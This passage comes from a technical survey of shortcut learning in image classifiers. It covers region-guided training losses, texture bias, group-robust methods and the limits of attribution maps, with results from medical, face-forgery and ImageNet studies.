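In the main experiments, Viviano and colleagues used validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images to choose λ and decide when to stop training. A developer with images from only one environment could not do this. The researchers therefore trained the networks again, five times per method, with λ fixed at 1 and validation images that had the same mix as the training images.

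For enlarged hearts, shuffled backgrounds (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still beat ordinary training (0.64). For pneumonia, every method had a below-chance AUC on the test images (0.33 to 0.43), even though GradMask reached 0.92 on the validation images. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing the settings on images from another environment. The developer need not know exactly how that environment differs.

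#### What follows from the X-ray results

Viviano and colleagues doubt that attribution maps can diagnose an overfitted network, though they limit this conclusion because they tested small medical datasets with large shifts. Their methods also do not control what a network learns inside the mask. A filter learned there can respond to a similar pattern elsewhere in a test image, so a map can highlight areas outside the mask even when the network learned nothing from them.

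The circle in the hospital test was not an outline of the heart, so a higher IoU shows only that attribution moved away from the edges. If these images resemble those of Zech and colleagues, in which most regions were enough to identify the source, a network could also identify the hospital from inside the circle. Both hospitals supplied images for both training and testing, so the test measures what happens when a known correlation reverses. A network could do well on it and still fail on images from a third hospital.

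The experiments show that a developer cannot choose between guided networks only by how well their maps overlap with the human annotations, because the network with the most overlap may classify no better than chance. This does not mean that relying on the right anatomy is useless.

### Vision transformers on new photographs

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, obtained much better results with everyday photographs. They fine-tuned each of seven existing vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet, on only 1,500 images with masks, three from each of 500 categories. Their attribution maps combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each part of the image contributes to the representation of the others.

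The total loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\big(2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}\big) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$$

The background term is the mean squared attribution outside the object. The foreground term pushes attribution on the object towards its maximum of 1, because the networks sometimes relied on just a few of the object's pixels. Its weight is small, so the network can still favour the most informative parts. The last term rewards confidence in whichever category the network predicts. Without it, the attribution maps came to resemble the masks, but accuracy collapsed.

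Chefer and colleagues measured the change in accuracy on several alternative test sets for ImageNet. They used either masks drawn by people or masks from TokenCut, a program that locates objects without human annotations. The table gives the average change over the seven networks, in percentage points.

| Test images | Human masks | Automatic masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong | +5.8 | +6.1 |
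| ObjectNet: objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R: art, sculptures and other renditions | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: drawings | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet-v2: new images like the originals | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet validation images | −0.8 | −0.5 |

ObjectNet's images came from a different source, and nobody reversed a particular correlation in them to favour the method. Chefer and colleagues chose their settings without using shifted images, unlike Viviano and colleagues in their main experiments. They used the highest learning rate that kept accuracy on held-out ImageNet images within 2–3% of its original value, and the same loss weights for every network.

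The pattern of gains is also consistent with the networks relying less on backgrounds. Gains were largest on photographs with unfamiliar surroundings and smallest on sketches, which often have no background. One original network labelled a lemon a golf ball because of the grass around it, and the adjusted network corrected the mistake. IoU between map and object rose for all seven networks, and the two whose maps improved least also gained the least accuracy on ImageNet-A.

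GradMask and the squared-gradient penalty helped less than the new loss when trained with the same human masks. A standard mid-sized transformer classified 16.0% of ImageNet-A images correctly before the adjustment, 17.5% with GradMask, 18.9% with the squared-gradient penalty and 24.1% with the new loss. The comparison may understate the older methods, because Chefer and colleagues applied them in a short adjustment instead of full training and found them hard to tune. They also note that input gradients are less stable for transformers than for convolutional networks.

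### Synthetic faces

Biometrics offers another demanding test, because fake-image detectors have to cope with forgery methods invented after they were trained. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell real faces from synthetic ones.

Boyd and colleagues showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. Participants chose which was which and marked the areas that supported their choice. They were right 69.2% of the time. Participants in an earlier experiment saw the same pairs without having to mark anything, and did no better than chance. The researchers averaged only the marks from correct answers into a map for each of 1,821 training images.

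Their loss compares this human map *h* with the network's class activation map *s*, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\|h - s\|^2 - 0.5\,\log p$$

Class activation mapping, an earlier method than Grad-CAM, multiplies each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the weight that connects it to the category's score, then adds the results. Computing the map takes only a forward pass, so training with it does not require a gradient of a gradient.

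The test set contained 600,000 synthetic faces from six generators and 100,000 real faces from different collections than those used in training. Boyd and colleagues describe all six generators as unseen, but only five were new. The sixth, StyleGAN2, had produced about half of the synthetic training faces. They chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on faces from the same two synthesis methods as in training, so they did not tune it on the new generators.

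Training with the human maps raised AUC for all four types of network tested, with ten runs each. Ordinary training on seven times as many images did not match this. Adding the loss to an existing detector raised its AUC from 0.554 to 0.591 (standard deviation 0.03 for both), which is still only slightly better than guessing.

When Boyd and colleagues replaced the human maps with automatic outlines of the facial regions, the outlines also helped, but less. Chefer and colleagues found automatic masks as good as human ones. The difference may lie in the task, since an outline of a lemon contains nearly everything the classifier should use, whereas an outline of a face does not show where the traces of forgery are. Boyd and colleagues also did not identify a particular shortcut, so the gain in their experiment could come from learning better evidence as well as from dropping misleading cues.

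### Contrasting the maps for two categories

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), a related group at the same university, developed the method further in *Divisive Decisions*. They point out that the earlier loss constrains only the map for the correct label. With two categories, however, the decision depends on the difference between their scores. A patch of skin that adds 5 to the score for "real" and 4 to the score for "synthetic" looks important on the map for "real", but it contributes only 1 to that difference.

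They tried three new losses. *Difference salience* subtracts one label's map from the other's and compares the result with the human map. *Per-class salience* matches the correct label's map to the human map and the other label's map to the inverse of the human map. *Contrast salience* also matches the correct label's map to the human map, but matches the other label's map to the inverse of the network's map for the correct label, which lets the network depart more from the human marks. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs with a DenseNet-121.

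| Loss | Synthetic faces | Iris attacks | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier loss, correct label only | 0.602 | 0.786 | 0.866 |
| Difference salience | 0.651 | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| Per-class salience | 0.651 | 0.752 | 0.856 |
| Contrast salience | 0.609 | 0.790 | 0.855 |

The baseline here already uses human maps, so the rise from 0.602 to 0.651 does not measure the benefit over ordinary training. The face images were the same as in the 2021 experiment, so most came from new sources. But the gain was limited to StyleGAN2 and three related generators. Difference salience raised AUC from 0.713 to 0.804 for StyleGAN2, which was in the training set, and from 0.602 to 0.693 for StyleGAN3. It lowered AUC for the other two generators, from 0.576 to 0.555 for ProGAN and from 0.376 to 0.348 for StarGAN. The StarGAN scores are below chance, meaning that the detector tended to rate StarGAN's synthetic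 faces as more real than the real ones.

In the iris task, the network has to recognise attempts to fool an iris scanner, for example with a printed photograph, a glass eye or a patterned contact lens. Piland and colleagues left each of seven attack types out of training in turn and tested the network on the missing type. Contrast salience did slightly better than the baseline on all seven, but by at most 0.006, which is too little to count as a gain in practice when the standard deviations between runs were 0.014 to 0.062. The other two losses did worse than the baseline on every type.

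The training and test X-rays came from one public collection, and all three new losses slightly lowered AUC on this task. Piland and colleagues included it as a case where generalisation to new sources was not needed.

### Chest X-rays with expert boxes

Most medical research with expert annotations still tests models on images from the same collection as the training images. *Attri-Net* reports experiments on three collections of chest X-rays. For two of them, CheXpert and ChestX-ray8, experts had annotated only a few hundred images. Organs lie in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so the researchers merged the available outlines for each disease into one mask and used it for every image that had no annotation of its own. The table shows the results with and without guidance.

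| Collection | Attribution inside the expert's region | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 20.7% → 40.0% | 0.873 → 0.848 |
| ChestX-ray8 (NIH) | 15.8% → 32.7% | 0.779 → 0.774 |
| VinDr-CXR | 7.5% → 20.4% | 0.789 → 0.782 |

Attribution inside the marked regions roughly doubled or more, while AUC fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the unguided networks used irrelevant features, which guidance excluded. As with the lower F1 scores on VOC and COCO, test images from the same source as the training images cannot confirm this. Training on one of the three collections and testing on another would have been more informative, but all the reported scores come from each collection's own test set.

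In a further *Attri-Net* experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert images with an enlarged heart. They then guided the network towards the centre of the image. The share of the tag's pixels that were among the top tenth of pixels in the average attribution map for the disease fell from 74.7% to 0.2%. They did not report accuracy on images where the tag no longer matched the diagnosis. The final classifier uses only the attribution map, but the network that produces the map receives the whole image and could in principle respond to the tag by changing the centre of the map. The result therefore does not prove that the tag had stopped influencing the diagnosis.

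Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, tested a wider range of losses on VinDr-CXR. They trained 224 networks, covering seven findings, eight losses (including ordinary training) and four penalty weights from 0.25 to 1. For each guided network, the penalty was the share of the most highlighted half of its Grad-CAM map that fell outside the radiologists' boxes.

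Median accuracy stayed about the same at every penalty weight, but the average fell slightly and results varied more as the weight increased. For fluid around the lungs, the paper's detailed example, guidance lowered the best validation accuracy by about 1%. A heavier penalty increased the share of total attribution inside the boxes but reduced the share of the most highlighted half inside them, which is the quantity the penalty should improve.

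The formula may explain this. It first converts the map to ones and zeros, so, like IoU, it usually provides no gradient for training, though the actual code may work differently. Faruqui and Dubey conclude that guidance makes explanations more faithful, but their measures only compare the maps with the boxes, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. All images came from one collection, so the experiment cannot show whether the better-placed maps would help at another hospital.

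## Shortcuts that no region can mark, and remedies without regions

Region guidance requires the shortcut and the intended feature to be in different parts of the image. A mask can separate a bird from the pond around it, but it cannot separate an object from its own colour, or the content of a scan from the effects of the scanner that made it. In other images, a mask can separate the object from its surroundings, but it excludes context that people would accept as evidence. In these cases developers need corrections that do not rely on regions, and the most common ones use labels for groups of images.

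### Colour and texture on the object

Coloured digits like those in the CDEP tests are the simplest example of the problem, because the shortcut is the colour of the digit itself. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, report that a simple convolutional network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. It classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM map for this mistake highlighted the digit, as a person would want, so a localisation loss would have penalised almost nothing.

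Texture raises the same difficulty in photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. From 160 object pictures and 48 textures, they produced 1,280 such cue-conflict images in 16 categories. All four networks tested had classified the original pictures and textures correctly.

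Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

One probable reason is that texture is enough to lower the training loss. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the correct ImageNet category among its top five answers for 70.0% of images. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. When trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network had a top-five accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Repainting discourages reliance on texture, much as background replacement discourages reliance on surroundings, and it requires no marked regions.

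### How strong the texture bias is today

Later networks choose shape more often. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured a shape bias of 60% for a large OpenCLIP network trained on images and their captions. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about the images. Changing the prompt could lower the shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, but not to the human level.

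*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest shape bias for a ResNet-50. The training images begin blurred, faint and nearly grey, then gain detail, contrast and colour on a timetable modelled on human eyesight from birth to age 25. A milder timetable gave a shape bias of 70% and raised ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%.

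| Observer or network | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet training | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted ImageNet | 81% |
| ResNet-50, developmental timetable | 90% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% |
| Vision-language models of 2023–24, multiple choice | 53–74% |

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that standard networks still mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict set, while networks trained with language guidance shifted towards shape.

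Researchers now disagree about what the score measures. Wolff and colleagues raised it by blurring the test images, without changing the network. They attribute most of the near-perfect score of Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, to its shrinking the input to 64 × 64 pixels. The repainted texture also covers the background of each picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing the texture from the background but leaving it on the object raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. Some of the apparent texture bias is therefore a response to the background, which a region annotation could mark.

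*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) avoided the conflict by removing one kind of information at a time. After fine texture was smoothed away, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. After each picture was cut into a 6 × 6 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, compared with 76% for people. The same architecture trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. Smoothing leaves some texture behind. Most of the test pictures were also ones a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so the exact percentages may not hold for harder images.

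Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that a ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% shape accuracy and 20% texture accuracy. They built a new set with separate, clearly recognisable shape and texture images and ranked the correct answer among all the categories. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original images and 0.49, effectively no preference, on theirs.

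The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture looks weak after these tests. The outcome matters less for region guidance than it seems, because local shape, texture and colour all lie inside the object's outline, and a mask cannot indicate which of them the network should use.

### Differences that cover the whole image

A scanner's brightness, a camera's colour balance or a hospital's compression settings can affect every pixel, so masking everything outside a lesion removes only some of the evidence of an image's source and leaves plenty inside the lesion. Suppose that pixel values have a standard deviation of 20 and one hospital's scans are brighter by 5. A single pixel is weak evidence of which hospital a scan came from. But if pixels vary independently, the average over a lesion of 100 × 100 pixels has a standard deviation of only 20/√10,000 = 0.2, which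 makes a difference of 5 unmistakable. Neighbouring pixels in real scans are correlated, so the average is less precise, but the network can still combine thousands of them.

Most regions of the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied revealed the hospital, which fits this account. Dembinsky and colleagues planted the same kind of cue by adding colour casts to pictures of clothing. Randomly adjusting brightness and colour during training can weaken such a cue if the developer knows which property varies and does not need it for the task.

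That second condition can fail in medicine. Burgert and colleagues trained networks on five medical collections and found that accuracy on most of them fell substantially when they removed colour. In skin and tissue images, colour is often part of the diagnosis, so a developer who suppressed it to remove differences between cameras would also remove signs of disease.

### Surroundings that count as evidence

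An annotator who draws a box decides that everything outside it is irrelevant. That decision can be wrong, as with the matchstick hidden by its own flame and the toy cars in the survey by Sauter and colleagues.

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers make this decision. They coded 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that few used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Most instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused social or ethical harm.

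The metal token on a chest X-ray is objectionable on all four grounds, but other cues are objectionable on only some of them. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both and neither causes the other, but the relationship is stable enough to make useful predictions. A bird's habitat is similar. A naturalist might use it to separate two species that look alike, and it would help on new photographs from the same region, but not on pictures from a zoo.

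A box records only a judgement about what is relevant, and applies it equally to every image. If the aim is good performance in a known range of places, keeping stable context may be better.

### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

When the cue is on the object, Stammer and colleagues let a person correct the network with a rule, such as "never focus on the color". This requires a network that represents colour separately from shape. The first part of their network divides the image into objects and fills in a table with each object's position, shape, size, material and colour. The second part classifies the scene from the table.

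In their example, the true category is any scene with a large cube and a large cylinder, but every large cube in the training images is grey. A heat map would correctly highlight the cube but would not show that its colour was the problem. Integrated gradients computed on the table instead score each entry. If the cube's scores were 0.3 for size, 0.3 for shape and 0.5 for colour, a squared penalty on colour would add 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss and leave size and shape unpenalised.

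The person can apply a rule to one image, one category or the whole collection, so a single sentence may replace thousands of masks. The full loss can combine these rules with ordinary region annotations. However, someone first has to choose the list of attributes and train the network to recognise them. This is practical for the computer-generated scenes in CLEVR-Hans, the test set that Stammer and colleagues built, but much harder for X-rays. The person also cannot write a rule about a cue that is not on the list.

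Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, work with an ordinary trained network. Their software computes attribution maps for many images of a category and groups similar maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every one. If one group points to an artefact, the person supplies two sets of images, one with the artefact and one without. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets at some layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction *v* that represents the artefact.

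One version of the method, P-ClArC, inserts a step that sets the activations' component along *v* to its usual value in images without the artefact:

$$a' = a - \big(v\cdot a - v\cdot \bar a_{\text{clean}}\big)\,v$$

For example, a layer might have two units, with activations of (5, 10) and an artefact direction of (0.6, 0.8). The component along that direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If this component is normally 1, the correction subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−1, 2), whose component is 1. The correction leaves the rest of the network unchanged and needs almost no training.

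The other version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to images or activations of every category and continues training. The artefact then no longer predicts any one category, so training favours other features. Anders and colleagues tested the approach on coloured digits, ImageNet, faces and skin lesions, and report that it substantially reduced reliance on the artefacts.

Neither version requires the artefact's location in the image, so both are suitable for shortcuts based on colour and texture. Both need enough examples with and without the artefact, and the two sets must differ mainly in the artefact. If the images with a coloured patch also show paler skin, *v* will partly represent skin tone. Subtracting *v* also removes any useful information that the network stores along the same direction.

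### Training for the worst group

Group labels take a different route. They record the shortcut's value in each image, for example "waterbird, land background", without explaining where or how the network detects it. Sagawa and colleagues, who made Waterbirds, used such labels to replace the average loss over all images with the average loss in the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

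where *n_g* is the number of training images in group *g*. In practice each group has a weight. After each step the software multiplies the weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. With four equal weights, losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and η = 0.1, the worst group's weight rises from 25% to 28.7%. It keeps rising until that group's loss falls.

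This alone is not enough for a large network, which may memorise the images without the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out. All four losses then approach zero, leaving nothing for the group weights to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevents a perfect fit. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.0% with ordinary training to 84.6%. The same penalty without the group weights lowered it to 21.3%.

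They improved the result to 90.5% by requiring a better fit in small groups, which are easier to memorise. The adjustment adds *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss. With *C* = 1, it adds 0.13 for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that only the final layer needs retraining. Ordinary training on Waterbirds teaches the earlier layers to detect both birds and backgrounds, but the final layer gives the background too much weight. They discarded that layer and fitted a new one on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

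The earlier example with one object feature and one background feature shows why this works. The background matched the label in 95% of images, so its best weight was ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. In a balanced set, the background matches the label in half of the images, so its best weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The object keeps its weight of 2, and the new rule scores 84% regardless of the backgrounds.

On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%. It takes little computing time and needs group labels only for the small balanced set, whereas group-robust training needs them for every training image. But it cannot use an intended feature that the earlier layers never learned. Those layers may well fail to learn it, since networks in experiments by Shah and colleagues ignored every feature but the simplest.

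More recent figures are in the same range. The region-free method that beat R4RR in Yang's 2026 comparison reached 90.4% on the standard Waterbirds. The 2025 test with a different mix of bird species showed that high scores can also depend on the exact groups.

### When no image breaks the shortcut

All these group methods need some images in which the shortcut doesn't match the label. If the background matches the label in 99% of images, the best weight on the background is ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, and if it matches in 100%, the best weight is infinite. With no such images, group-robust training cannot give more weight to the missing groups, and last-layer retraining has no balanced set to use.

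A region annotation can still distinguish the two features, which is why boxes could help on Waterbirds-100. With masks, a developer can also replace backgrounds to create the missing groups, such as landbirds on water. These edited images may contain new cues, such as sharp edges, so a few real images from these groups are still valuable for testing and for choosing λ.

When the shortcut is known and a few hundred exceptions to it are labelled, retraining the last layer takes less effort than training with region annotations and has better evidence behind it. Region annotations are most useful when exceptions are missing or there are too many irrelevant cues to name.

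### Several shortcuts at once

Group labels become impractical as the number of shortcuts grows. Two categories and three two-valued cues give 16 groups. If each cue independently matches the label in 95% of images, all three mismatch it in one image in 8,000 (0.05³).

Correcting for only some of the cues can make a network rely more on the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made a dataset of city and country cars in which both the background and an extra object beside the car usually matched the label. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues often increased reliance on the other, including group methods that had labels for only one. On ImageNet, where networks also used a watermark as a cue for cartons, some remedies for texture or background made the networks more dependent on the watermark.

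To see how this can happen, suppose the object-and-background example has a second cue that matches the label in 90% of images, independently of the other features. Its weight is then ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20.

| Rule | Second cue matches | Second cue misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Object, background and second cue | 99% | 87% |
| Object and second cue | 98% | 46% |

With the usual backgrounds, a misleading second cue lowers the first rule's accuracy by only 11 points, because the background outweighs the cue. Once a remedy removes the background, only the noisy object feature can offset the second cue, and the loss grows to 52 points even though the cue's weight has not changed. A network that continues training may also increase that weight, since it has to replace the evidence from the background.

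Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each known type of shortcut and combining them, which again requires a list of the shortcuts. A mask around the car covers both the background and the extra object, even if nobody has noticed the object. It does not cover the car's paint, and if paint colour also predicts the label, a network that can no longer use the surroundings is more likely to rely on paint colour.

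## Whether a corrected attribution map means a corrected model

A localisation loss uses an attribution map to change a network, and many studies then judge the network by the same kind of map. The main objection is that a map stops being good evidence once it becomes a training target. Training can lower the loss by making the network rely less on the shortcut, or by changing the network so that it still relies on the shortcut but the map no longer shows it. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this objection to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it.

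A small example shows how a map can improve while the network gets worse. Suppose a network's score is

$$\text{object} + 3\tanh(k \times \text{background})$$

where the background is +1 or −1, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off near −1 and +1. With *k* = 1, the input gradient is 1 for the object and 1.26 for the background, so 44% of the attribution falls on the object. Reversing the background changes the score by 4.6. If training raises *k* to 5, the background's gradient drops to 0.003 and the object gets 99.7% of the attribution, but reversing the background now changes the score by 6.0. Training against perturbations can catch this if the perturbations are large enough to reverse the background.

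As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, researchers have also shown that a trained network's attribution maps can change a great deal while its predictions stay nearly the same.

Guidance also tends to correct the kind of map used in training more than other kinds. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares six correction methods by how strongly the maps still highlight a known shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, the squared-gradient penalty lowered this score from 23.1% to 0.0% for integrated gradients, which are closely related to the maps it penalises. It lowered the score only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Test accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, so the penalty had worked, but LIME still highlighted the shortcut much more than integrated gradients did.

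The same comparison includes the skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches. A penalty on Grad-CAM maps lowered the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9%, while test accuracy stayed at 88.4%. If the patches also predict the diagnosis in the test images, a network that stopped using them might not gain accuracy, so these results do not show whether the model changed.

### Sanity checks on attribution maps

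Some attribution methods depend little on the network they are supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, though it can still only guess on new images. In both cases, a map that explains what the original network learned should change substantially.

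Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data.

For integrated gradients and input times gradient, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the attributions almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several more blocks of layers had been randomised. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture shapes the map, especially when the background is black and its pixels are zero. An untrained network could therefore get a respectable EPG score on such images, so studies that report EPG should also report the score of an untrained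 network.

The outcome of these tests also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that each contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary input gradient both passed these tests. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore be informative on another.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A map passes if it changes with the weights, but it can do that and still miss a shortcut, as the input gradient does in the tanh example. Adebayo and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, which had not been trained to produce maps that look right.

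### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Attribution maps have exposed real shortcuts, such as the agar around the sugar beet leaves, but these cases don't show how many shortcuts the maps missed. To measure this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category.

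They determined which networks used the cue by adding it to images that the network assigned to other categories and counting how many switched to the category that the cue accompanied in training. This test did not use attribution maps. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if, for every cue and category, fewer than 10% did.

Next they compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. The table gives the results for images with a hospital tag.

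| Task | Input gradient, network uses tag | Input gradient, network ignores tag | Integrated gradients, network uses tag | Integrated gradients, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network ignored it as when the network used it. For dogs, the normal network's input gradient was even slightly closer to the ideal map. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

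A person who doesn't know about the tag may also have only images without it to look at. On those images, the two networks' input gradients had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but by their own guide, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity. The maps evidently differed, though a person could not tell from the difference alone what is wrong.

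Their study with 200 participants tested this more directly. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, and most also saw one of three kinds of explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image. The warning did not change either median. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had both the warning and a method that tests for a concept named in advance.

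Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They criticised the similarity scores because, in a simple test, one of them gave maps of pure noise 0.965 and perfect maps 1.000. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then used the maps from 70 of each to train a classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart. On maps from the remaining networks, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

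The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and training the detector required many networks already known either to use the shortcut or not to use it, which a developer with only one network they suspect would not have. The result still suggests that comparing maps across networks can reveal more than inspecting them one at a time.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) develops this idea by dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by attribution and using a statistical test to compare the rankings of three networks over a whole dataset. The first is the network under examination, the second predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and the third is a baseline. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adapts the comparison to single images. If the examined network and the attribute predictor emphasise the same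 areas after the software removes what each shares with the baseline, the examined network may be using the attribute. Someone still has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to regions of specific training images. They report that this reveals patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution maps miss.

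### Maps that are both plausible and faithful

These failures make maps a weak training signal, as Ghitu and colleagues also argue, but guidance could still work when the maps are accurate. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) argue in *VisFIS* that it does, based on experiments on visual question answering. They were responding to Shrestha and colleagues' finding that HINT worked equally well with random annotations.

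The method adds four terms to the ordinary loss. The first trains the network to answer correctly when given only the relevant parts of the image. The second trains it to be uncertain when given only the irrelevant parts. The third penalises attribution on irrelevant parts, and the fourth rewards similarity between the attribution map and the human annotation.

The table shows results on computer-generated scenes with exact annotations. The mix of answers to each type of question differs between the training set and the shifted test set. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the network's scores and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

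| Training | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, shifted | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Random parts hidden | 71.7% | 39.1% | 17.3 |
| Irrelevant parts hidden | 71.9% | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Map matched to annotation | 72.0% | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| All four terms | 72.8% | 43.8% | 22.7 |

With random annotations, the full method reached 33.3% accuracy on shifted images, less than training on labels alone, so the human annotations mattered. On two sets of real photographs, the full method raised accuracy on shifted images by about 2 to 3 points.

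The best network's maps were less plausible than those of the network trained on labels alone. Across all the networks, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14. Ying and colleagues explain this by distinguishing faithful maps from unfaithful ones. They measured faithfulness by keeping only the parts of the image that the map ranked highest, or by removing them. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should stay high when only those parts are kept and fall when they are removed.

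They analysed 4 million predictions this way. When the map was highly faithful, the network was right about 90% of the time at maximum plausibility and about 12.5% of the time at minimum plausibility. When the map was unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. This supports the idea behind guidance, since a network that uses the relevant object tends to answer correctly.

It does not show that training on maps produces such networks. Ying and colleagues note that the relationship may not be causal. The relationship could also differ in tasks where the shortcut usually gives the right answer. For example, a network that recognises ducks by the water has faithful but implausible maps and is still right on most matched images. The networks in Ying and colleagues' study also received descriptions of detected objects instead of pixels, which makes relevant evidence much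 easier to separate from irrelevant evidence.

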